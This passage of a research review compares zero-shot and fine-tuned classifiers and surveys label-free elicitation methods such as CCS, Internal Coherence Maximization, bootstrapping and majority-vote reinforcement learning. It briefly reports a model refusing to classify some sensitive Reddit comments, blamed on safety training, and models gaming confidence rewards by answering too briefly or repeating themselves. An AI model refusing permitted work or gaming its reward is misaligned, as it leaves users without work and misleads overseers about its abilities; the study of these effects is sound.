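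Labels still help when they match the task. *DSEBench* (2025) tests dataset search, scoring retrievers by how near the top of the list the relevant datasets appear. The best retriever without training on the task scored 36.5. Another retriever, coCondenser, rose from 33.3 to 41.5 after fine-tuning on the task's labels.

*CLaRa* (2025), by contrast, reports that a retriever trained without relevance labels ranked documents better than a version trained with them. The retriever was trained on how well a language model could produce the right answer from the documents the retriever chose. This method doesn't require anyone to judge the documents, but it does require questions with answers, which are labels for a closely related task.

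### Large prompted models against small trained ones

GPT-6 Luna comes within a point of a small encoder without using task labels, but it is also much larger. The near tie could mean that labels no longer matter, or that they help as much as a very large increase in size. Only comparing the same model with and without labels can separate these explanations, and in such comparisons the model trained on labels scores higher. With 500 labels, Qwen3.5-4B beat its zero-shot score by 3.1 to 21.9 points on Iqbal and colleagues' five datasets. Some of this gain came from a poor zero-shot prompt, since a different format raised the untrained model's score on financial sentiment by 9.6 points. In Meher's test, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 72.9%, while one of the same size given only a prompt scored 31.3%.

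More parameters do not always help a trained model either. The fine-tuned Llama did worse than ConfliBERT, an encoder about seventy times smaller, with 110 million parameters. ConfliBERT had 170,623 labels to train on, and its developers had pretrained it on texts about armed conflict.

The evidence is mixed on whether zero-shot performance improves as models grow. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) tested 38 models zero-shot on 22 English datasets covering sentiment, topic, intent and emotion. Larger size mainly helped instruction-tuned language models and rerankers, which are built to judge how well a document fits a query and can also judge how well a category fits a text. The best model, a reranker with 8 billion parameters, had a macro-F1 of 72, compared with 67 for the best language model with 4 to 12 billion. Size helped embedding models, the kind that retrievers use, much less. The scores of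 models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another levelled off as the models grew. Aarab did not fine-tune any model on the test tasks, so the benchmark cannot show whether the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned models closes with scale.

Other studies show gains from size on some tasks and none on others. In Piccolo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 improved from 57 with 2 billion parameters to about 66.5 with 4 billion. Jev and GPT-6 Luna, whose sizes are undisclosed, scored about four points higher. On the Reddit comments, however, Llama-3 did no better with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and GPT-5 did not clearly beat GPT-4o on the South Slavic texts. On the Japanese clinical texts, a general model with 120 billion parameters scored 26.5, while MedGemma, with 27 billion, scored 33.7. Size seems to help least where a model hasn't learned a field's terms or an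 annotator's standards, though none of these studies tested that directly.

### Labels inside the zero-shot systems

Nearly all the zero-shot systems in these studies had been through post-training, so they were not strictly unsupervised. For example, the rerankers and sentence-inference models in Aarab's benchmark learned from labelled pairs. So even if a zero-shot system clearly beat a fine-tuned encoder, labels for other tasks could have replaced labels for the task being tested.

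Piccolo and colleagues tested two models built from the same base model, Qwen3.5-2B and a decision model called Strands Decider 2B. Alibaba tuned Qwen3.5-2B to follow instructions, while Strands Decider's developers trained it to choose among options, partly by having it imitate a model twice its size. Strands Decider scored 66.9 on the emotion datasets and Qwen3.5-2B scored 57.1. Qwen3.5-2B's score did not change when the researchers read the probabilities of the four emotions directly from it, as a decision model would report them. The difference therefore came from training after pretraining, not from the form of the answer.

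Such training can also lower a score. The developers of Nimble-9B, a decision model, trained a small adapter on top of Qwen3.5-9B with 2,676 synthetic examples. Nimble-9B scored 12 points below Qwen3.5-9B on financial sentiment, mostly because it called neutral news positive. In the Reddit study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42 with general category names, compared with 50 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sonnet refused to classify some sensitive comments. Lee and colleagues blame its safety training. These zero-shot scores may therefore understate or overstate what pretraining alone contributes, and only tests that start from a base model, like those of Wen and colleagues, can measure that contribution.

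### Test data in the training text

As with GPT-3, a large model's training text may include public test sets, so the model may remember answers instead of working them out. This problem, called contamination, also affects encoders. For instance, XLM-EMO's developers had trained it on one of the emotion collections, so Piccolo and colleagues left that collection out of its results. But large commercial models learn from far more text, which their developers seldom disclose, so contamination usually favours zero-shot models.

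Training a model on material close to a test can greatly raise its score. A later release of Nimble-9B, whose training data include public TREC questions, scored 96.3 on TREC-6, almost as high as DeBERTa with all the labels. The release that Iqbal and colleagues used scored 87.2. Even if the new data contained none of the test questions, the later release is no longer a model without task labels.

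Of the 1,076 test requests in HWU64, 614 also appear in MASSIVE, another public dataset. When Iqbal and colleagues removed them, all the systems lost 2.2 to 5.9 points, including the encoders they had trained themselves. Because the encoders lost points too, the remaining requests may just be harder, and the drop is not clear evidence that the zero-shot systems had memorized the removed ones.

Contamination might also explain part of the South Slavic result. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues kept their genre and topic test sets private so that language models could not train on them, but the sentiment sets are public, and language models did best on sentiment. The broad sentiment categories are another plausible reason. The study can't separate these explanations, but a test on a private set of parliamentary speeches with sentiment labels would.

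Aarab excluded models whose documentation lists the test datasets as training targets, which removes only documented overlap. Testing on new labels is safer. Lee and colleagues ran their tests before publishing their labels, so the models could have seen the Reddit comments but not the annotator's decisions.

GoEmotions has been public for years, and the three best zero-shot systems still lost on it by at least 17 points, so public availability does not guarantee a zero-shot win. Where a trained model wins on a public test, contamination of the zero-shot system would only have made the trained model's lead look smaller. A zero-shot win on a public test, such as the one on BRIGHTER, is weaker evidence until someone repeats it on posts and labels that the models can't have seen.

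## Getting a pretrained model to label data for itself

Testing what a model can learn from unlabelled text alone requires starting from a base model. One approach is to have the model label a set of examples and then treat these pseudo-labels as correct. The shop could have a base model sort its messages, then train the same model on the results. If the third premise of the argument from scale is right, and labels mostly bring out what a model has already learned, the model's own labels should work about as well as the clerk's.

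The difficulty is choosing a labelling without knowing which is right. Even twenty messages can be sorted into two categories in more than a million ways. Researchers therefore look for the labelling whose labels are most consistent with one another, judged by simple logic or the model's predictions.

### Searching a model's activations for truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for answers in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people may repeat a common misconception even if its activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

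1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two versions is true and the other is false.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the word itself.
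4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability that the statement is true. The language model's own parameters stay fixed.

The probe has no labels to learn from. Instead, training minimises a loss with two parts, where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss measures consistency. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by always assigning 0.5 to both, so the second part is small only if one of the probabilities is close to 0, which rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

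But probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01. Reversing all the probe's answers leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can sort the questions into two groups but can't determine which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the gold labels and reported the higher accuracy, which uses a very small amount of information from the labels. They also outlined a way to identify the "Yes" group without labels, using statements joined by "and", which are true only if both parts are.

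Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels, so it closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the supervised probe. Some of the five models had already learned from labels for other tasks. On GPT-J, which had only learned to predict text, the scores were lower but the pattern was similar. CCS scored 61.7%, prompting 56.0% and the supervised probe 78.1%.

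Some evidence suggests that the probe picks up something general. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly above the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. However, correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

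Properties other than truth can also divide statements consistently. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that unsupervised elicitation methods do worse when truth competes with a feature that is more salient to the model.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Wen and colleagues call their own method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It works with the model's predictions instead of its activations, and it scores a whole set of labels at once. The main part of the score is mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ with label yᵢ, the researchers put all the other examples and their labels in the prompt and record the probability the base model gives to yᵢ. They then add up the logarithms:

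P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here D is the labelled set. P(D) is high if the labels appear to follow a single rule that the model recognises, because it can then infer each label from the rest. But the rule could be trivial. If every example has the label "true", the model easily predicts another "true". ICM therefore subtracts a penalty I(D), which counts contradictions such as two different answers to one sum that are both labelled correct. The full score is

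U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search, without consulting any labelled data.

Their own illustration has four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
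4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small checks that a program works, and hacking them means passing them without doing the job. Statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. Of the sixteen possible labellings, four avoid both contradictions. The table scores three of those four, along with the labelling that calls everything true. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity each row uses the same one for all four labels. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

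| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | 50 · P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.96 | −8.2 | 4 | −12.2 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |

The first labelling scores highest. Labelling every statement true is slightly more predictable, but the penalty outweighs that advantage. The last row treats both honesty and hacking tests as acceptable, which fits no rule the model has learned. The third row reverses every label in the first. CCS could not have distinguished those two labellings, but ICM can, because the statements contain the word "harmless" and the model has learned from text how people use it.

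With thousands of examples nobody can score every labelling, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Choose eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try each consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
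4. Recalculate U(D). If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Lower T and return to step 2.

T is called the temperature, and the procedure imitates simulated annealing, a search technique named after the slow cooling of metal. T starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 2 about 82% of the time at the first step, but only about 21% of the time by the thousandth. This lets it back out of a poor labelling early on, and its labels become more stable later.

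The repair in step 3 matters because the penalty for contradictions is weak. With α at 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by no more than a 0.04 drop in P(D) would. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions.

The number of starting labels also matters. With none, the model performed near chance because it had too little context to understand the task. When the researchers labelled every example at the start, either at random or by zero-shot prediction, the search often got stuck. Starting with eight wrong labels did only moderate harm, because later steps corrected them.

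### How ICM compares with gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama base models on the labels ICM produced, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The GSM8K task here is to judge whether a proposed solution to an arithmetic problem is correct. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and the gender task is to choose which of two blog posts is more likely to be by a man. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

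| Task | CCS | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on gold or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (gold) |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 (gold) |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks, and on Alpaca it beat labels that each came from a single annotator. The CCS figures overstate that method's performance, because Wen and colleagues used test labels to choose both the best network layer and the direction.

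Wen and colleagues tested whether any labels as accurate as ICM's would work equally well, as they would if the model just tolerated wrong labels. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels worked much better in prompts. The researchers suspect that this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, mistakes included.

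The gender task is the paper's example of an ability in which models exceed people. Five annotators were right on about 60% of test examples and 53.8% of the examples they labelled for training. Prompting a model with those training labels did not bring out its full ability, whereas ICM reached about 80% accuracy. Gold labels also existed, because the bloggers had stated their gender, and the model did as well with those as with ICM.

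On TruthfulQA, ICM was moderately worse than gold labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and about equal to them with the 70-billion-parameter model. The argument from scale predicts this pattern, but the evidence covers only two models and one task.

### An assistant trained on its own preferences

For preference tuning, developers often train a reward model to score replies, then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to earn high scores. Wen and colleagues used ICM to have the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant.

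Such examples are too long to fit together in one prompt. The researchers therefore split them into groups, fine-tuned the model on all but one group, and had it relabel the remaining group. Repeating this for every group approximates mutual predictability.

A production-grade reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded the two assistants. Their average scores were about the same, but the unsupervised assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, reaching a given level about 2.5 times as quickly on chat. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where answers are more clear-cut. If the grader had learned from similar human labels, it may have favoured the human-supervised assistant.

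Unsupervised training did better in an earlier experiment with weaker models. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a June 2025 post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that an unsupervised assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart, according to a grader based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two experiments used different data and graders, so the change from a win to a draw does not establish a trend.

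Both assistants still relied on a person to describe the task, which was to judge whether one reply is "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The June post says that ICM gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves. ICM also depends on the model already having the concept. It did no better than chance when the "better" poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

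### Random labels and simple bootstrapping

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which of ICM's components are necessary by trying a series of simpler methods on the same datasets (*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*).

The simplest method was to put a few examples in the prompt and label half of them true and half false at random. This recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many gold labels. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from seeing what the examples look like and what form the answer should take. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy to within one percentage point of gold-label prompting. Random labels helped less on GSM8K, where accuracy reached about 61%, compared with about 68% for gold labels.

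These results are good evidence for elicitation, because random labels can only bring out an ability the model already has. They also make ICM's match with gold labels less remarkable. On Alpaca, correct labels in a prompt helped hardly more than random ones, so any reasonable method would have matched gold labels.

Bootstrapping closed most of the remaining gap. The researchers collected the model's zero-shot predictions and used eight at a time as the labelled examples in new prompts. They then used the predictions from those prompts as examples in longer ones. After each round, they made the labels consistent. For example, if two solutions to a problem gave different answers, at most one could keep the label "true". This closed 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting. Fine-tuning the model on labels made this way closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the original model and one fine-tuned on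 gold labels.

Bootstrapping also takes much less compute. ICM compares each new label with all the existing ones, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours on four high-end graphics processors to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. Using the published code, with settings its developers confirmed, they saw label accuracy on Alpaca rise to about 75% and then fall to about 46% before the search had finished its 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would require gold labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

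The original results are unlikely to be a simple mistake. Wen and colleagues found them suspiciously good, so they removed the gold labels from their files and repeated the runs. One of them also independently obtained the same findings with different code and another base model. But others using the same settings have failed to get the method to work, so a company could not yet rely on it.

The TruthfulQA result has a more specific flaw. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that dataset came from the gold labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same gold label, so the model must label them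 all true or all false. A model that assigns high probability to London being a capital then gets the other three right without evaluating them separately.

ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore not a strictly unsupervised result. The leak may not account for much of it, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately when they dropped the consistency rule. But they also used TruthfulQA to compare models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A larger model is more likely to be sure of at least one answer to each question, so it could gain more from the leak, which may explain some of the apparent effect of scale.

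### Predicting many answers together

A second group of researchers arrived at a similar idea independently. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, call it joint inference. Ordinary zero-shot prompting answers each question separately. Joint inference looks for the set of answers that is most probable as a whole:

p(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N) = p(y₁ | x₁) · p(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) · …

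The method conditions each answer on the questions and answers before it, and averages over many random orders so that no particular order matters. ICM instead conditions each label on all the others.

The researchers developed two ways to approximate the best set. In unsupervised fine-tuning, a trainable copy of the model answers a batch of questions one by one, the original model scores how probable the answers are together, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. An extra term rewards the copy for using all the categories about equally often, because otherwise it tends to give every question the same answer. Unsupervised in-context learning changes no parameters. It puts the model's own answers in the prompt as examples and has the model answer again for several rounds, much as in bootstrapping.

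They tested both on 13 language datasets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives accuracy on five of them and the average for all 13. The supervised prompts contained gold labels, and supervised fine-tuning used every labelled training example.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Prompt, own labels | Prompt, gold labels | Fine-tuned, no labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
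| Amazon, sentiment of reviews | 65.5 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| DBPedia, topics | 72.4 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| MNLI, inference between sentences | 34.3 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 72.0 | 84.7 |
| HellaSwag, how a passage continues | 46.0 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 87.1 |
| TREC, types of question | 42.7 | 59.0 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 93.7 |
| Average of 13 | 60.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 90.1 |

Unsupervised fine-tuning came close to full supervision on 6 of the 13 datasets, mostly ones about sentiment or topic. It trailed by 32 points on TREC and by 22 on HellaSwag. Like zero-shot assistants, it did best where categories have their everyday meaning. TREC's six question types are a scheme somebody designed, which was hard for the model to infer from the questions alone.

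Joint inference produced its largest gain on arithmetic, where it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math, a small model specialised in mathematics, from 52.2% to 91.4%, compared with 89.9% using gold examples. Llama's accuracy on the same problems rose only from 42.5% to 52.8%. Wen and colleagues warn that Qwen models have a serious leakage problem, and that even training them with random rewards raises their benchmark scores, so Qwen's larger gain is weak evidence for the method.

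Gadetsky and colleagues also state that joint inference can help only if the model would do better with gold examples in its prompt than without them. This supports the elicitation view, because the method supplies a substitute for those examples and relies on the model's existing ability to use them.

### Moral judgements and the opinions of groups

Two later projects applied ICM to questions on which people disagree. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) used it with four open models to label statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for every model. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on these labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human ones. However, the paper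 describes fine-tuning chat models on the human labels and base models on ICM's, so the difference may not come from the labels alone.

On ETHICS, a set of scenarios built around several moral theories, ICM helped more with some theories than others. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy from 67% zero-shot to 96% on common-sense cases, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian ones, where the model judges which of two events is more pleasant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged about 12 points more than the 8-billion-parameter one.

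The researchers also report that ICM reduced the error rate on statements about human rights from 12.0% for base models to 4.1%. That benchmark measures how consistently a model affirms rights for different groups, so a model that labelled every statement true would make no errors. This result is hard to interpret because ICM's best-known failure is giving everything the same label.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, asked whether a model can work out what a particular group thinks. Feng had also worked on the original ICM. For each group, such as Nigerians or Republicans, a base model labelled survey questions or replies, and the researchers put these labels in the prompt of the corresponding chat model. The results are thus without task labels, but not strictly unsupervised. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM's labels and gold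 labels gave nearly equal results on four tests:

| Test | ICM's labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions by country (%) | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| Opinions by US political affiliation (%) | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Preferred style of reply (%) | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| Written answers on political questions (score out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

The researchers repeated the test of equally accurate but less coherent labels. With these in the prompt, accuracy fell by about eight points on the two opinion surveys, and on the survey by country it was no better than with no examples. Coherent labels evidently help a model recognise the group, even when some of them are wrong.

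They also ran six models from three families, which makes this one of the better tests of scale. On opinions by country, only the largest model did as well with ICM's labels as with gold labels, while the others recovered half to two-thirds of the gain from gold labels. On styles of reply, the smaller model in each family gained more from ICM than the larger one. The smallest OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse with ICM's labels than with none on three of the four tests. Scale therefore helped on the hardest task and made it easier to reach a minimum level of ability, but its effect was not uniform.

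### What it means to match a few thousand labels

Each of these methods matches supervision at a particular number of labels, usually a small one. Wen and colleagues' main training sets had 2,048 to 2,560 examples. Alizadeh and colleagues found ICM expensive to run and sampled about 0.1% of Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgements. A company that already had all 1.7 million would want to know how ICM compares with a model trained on all of them.

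Shrivastava and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on GSM8K and Alpaca, which each have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. Training on about 30,000 gold labels instead of about 2,000 raised accuracy by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less from the extra examples, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to 50% or 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data, because the model kept relabelling examples as it trained. Fixing the labels in advance prevented this, but bootstrapping still gained nothing from the larger set.

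The researchers' explanation is that long training on gold labels probably teaches the model something new, whereas a short run mostly brings out what it already knows. Pseudo-labels fit this explanation. A few hundred are enough to show the model what the task is, but the next 28,000 come from the same model and repeat its mistakes, which gold labels keep correcting. ICM might do better on large sets, but Shrivastava and colleagues tested only their simpler methods at that size.

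The gap between unsupervised and supervised methods also depends on how the supervised method uses its labels. On HellaSwag, the joint-inference prompt scored 58.2% with the model's own labels and 59.1% with gold labels. Fine-tuning on all the labels scored 87.1%, 29 points above the unsupervised prompt. Mahbub and colleagues compared ICM only with a prompt containing gold labels, so their results don't show how much better fine-tuning on a large survey would have done.

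Only one of these experiments varies both the model and the number of human labels. Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of paired replies. Using 5,000 unlabelled pairs, ICM beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku but only 6% with Sonnet. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM did slightly better with Haiku but worse with Sonnet.

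ICM improved with the stronger model, from an average of 0.69 to 0.79, but supervised training improved more, which is the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts. Much of the difference came from two difficult parts of the test, where most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66. The gender experiment shows how the reversal Wen and colleagues expect from superhuman models could happen, but on RewardBench the human labels were good enough for the stronger model to learn more from them.

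ICM scored 77.0% on GSM8K, while training on about 2,500 gold labels gave 78.1%, so ICM replaces at most about that many labels. It may replace far fewer, because Wen and colleagues did not report supervised scores for smaller numbers of labels. The shop's clerk can sort perhaps 500 messages in an afternoon, so ICM could still save the shop a useful amount of work, up to five afternoons. A company with 30,000 sorted messages in its archive would probably lose accuracy by ignoring them.

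A few human labels can also help more when combined with pseudo-labels. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM predicted Nigerian opinions poorly, perhaps because the pretraining text contained too little about them. They then took the four questions on which the model was least certain, fixed their labels to the true survey answers, and ran ICM again. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. The gains for Britain and Indonesia were smaller, and each country had only 180 questions, but in all three countries human answers helped most where the model's own labels were least consistent with one another.

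## Reinforcement learning without answer keys

Internal Coherence Maximization and its simpler alternatives look for one good set of labels and then train the model on it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, receives a reward and tries again, so it can produce new labels as it improves. If those labels come from the model's own answers, they can also get worse as training continues.

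### Rewards from an answer key

For mathematics, developers usually have an answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe the standard procedure in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, for example eight.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the key.
3. Each attempt that matches earns a reward of 1, and each of the others earns 0.
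4. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The most common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt a weight called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers often also penalize the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

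Nobody has to write out the reasoning, but somebody has to supply an answer to every problem, so this is supervised training.

### Rewards from a majority vote

*TTRL* uses test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. A majority vote among the model's own answers replaces the answer key. The model attempts each problem 64 times, and training uses 32 of those attempts. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

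| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but those in science are small or absent. The method helped the larger general-purpose Qwen model somewhat more, with an average gain of 18.7 points at 32 billion parameters compared with 14.7 at 7 billion. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the true answers to MATH-500, which would normally invalidate the test, to see how much the model could gain from those questions. Training on votes produced nearly the same result.

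Voting can work even when the vote often picks the wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is 7 and eight attempts give 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 20. The vote picks 3, so both attempts that gave 3 are wrongly rewarded and the attempt that gave 7 wrongly gets nothing. But the other five attempts are wrong and correctly get nothing, so five of the eight rewards are right. On AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer only 37% of the time at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right.

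But the 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards are. When the vote is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, and the correct rewards only discourage other wrong answers.

The gains were also smaller on harder problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and by 16.8 points on the hardest. On the easiest problems, the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of the improvement may have come from finishing within the limit rather than from better mathematics.

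### Rewards from confidence

Some methods reward the model's confidence in its own words instead of agreement between attempts. One such reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. Other methods reward low entropy, meaning that the probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, or use the probability of the whole response as the reward.

He and colleagues note that the papers proposing these rewards reported encouraging early gains. In their own comparison of four confidence rewards and majority voting on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, all five rewards failed, in three different ways. One reward was the probability of the whole response. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it favours short responses. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and a hundred have 0.00003.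 The model trained on this reward learned to answer too briefly. The entropy rewards use an average over tokens, which the models learned to lower by repeating themselves. The models trained on self-certainty and majority voting got worse most slowly.

### Why random rewards can help

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information about the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were based on the true answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards helped Llama and OLMo 2 models little or made them worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

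Researchers disagree about what causes the gain. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can strengthen habits the model learned in pretraining, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

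Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test problems.

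*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests a more general mechanism, in which some random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour already present in a model's attempts. Experiments support this, since an OLMo 2 model's response to random rewards depended on how much information the prompt contained.

All these explanations attribute the gain to elicitation, because random rewards can't teach a model mathematics. They also make other results on Qwen harder to interpret. Voting raised the same model's score on MATH-500 by 36.7 points, more than random rewards did, but the two experiments used different settings, so the difference doesn't measure what the votes contributed. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

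### How voting sharpens a model's first preference

He and colleagues analysed what majority voting does to a single problem. They start from the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved. The best response to a fixed reward has a known form:

new probability of an attempt = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Attempts that give the majority answer have a reward of 1, so the update multiplies their probability by e^(1/β) before dividing by Z. All other attempts have a reward of 0, and their probability is only divided by Z. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then

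new p = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If e^(1/β) is 2, each full update doubles the odds of the majority answer. An answer that starts at 40% has odds of 2 to 3, which become 4 to 3, 8 to 3 and 16 to 3. The table also shows a second answer that starts at 25%.

| Full updates | Majority answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 7% |

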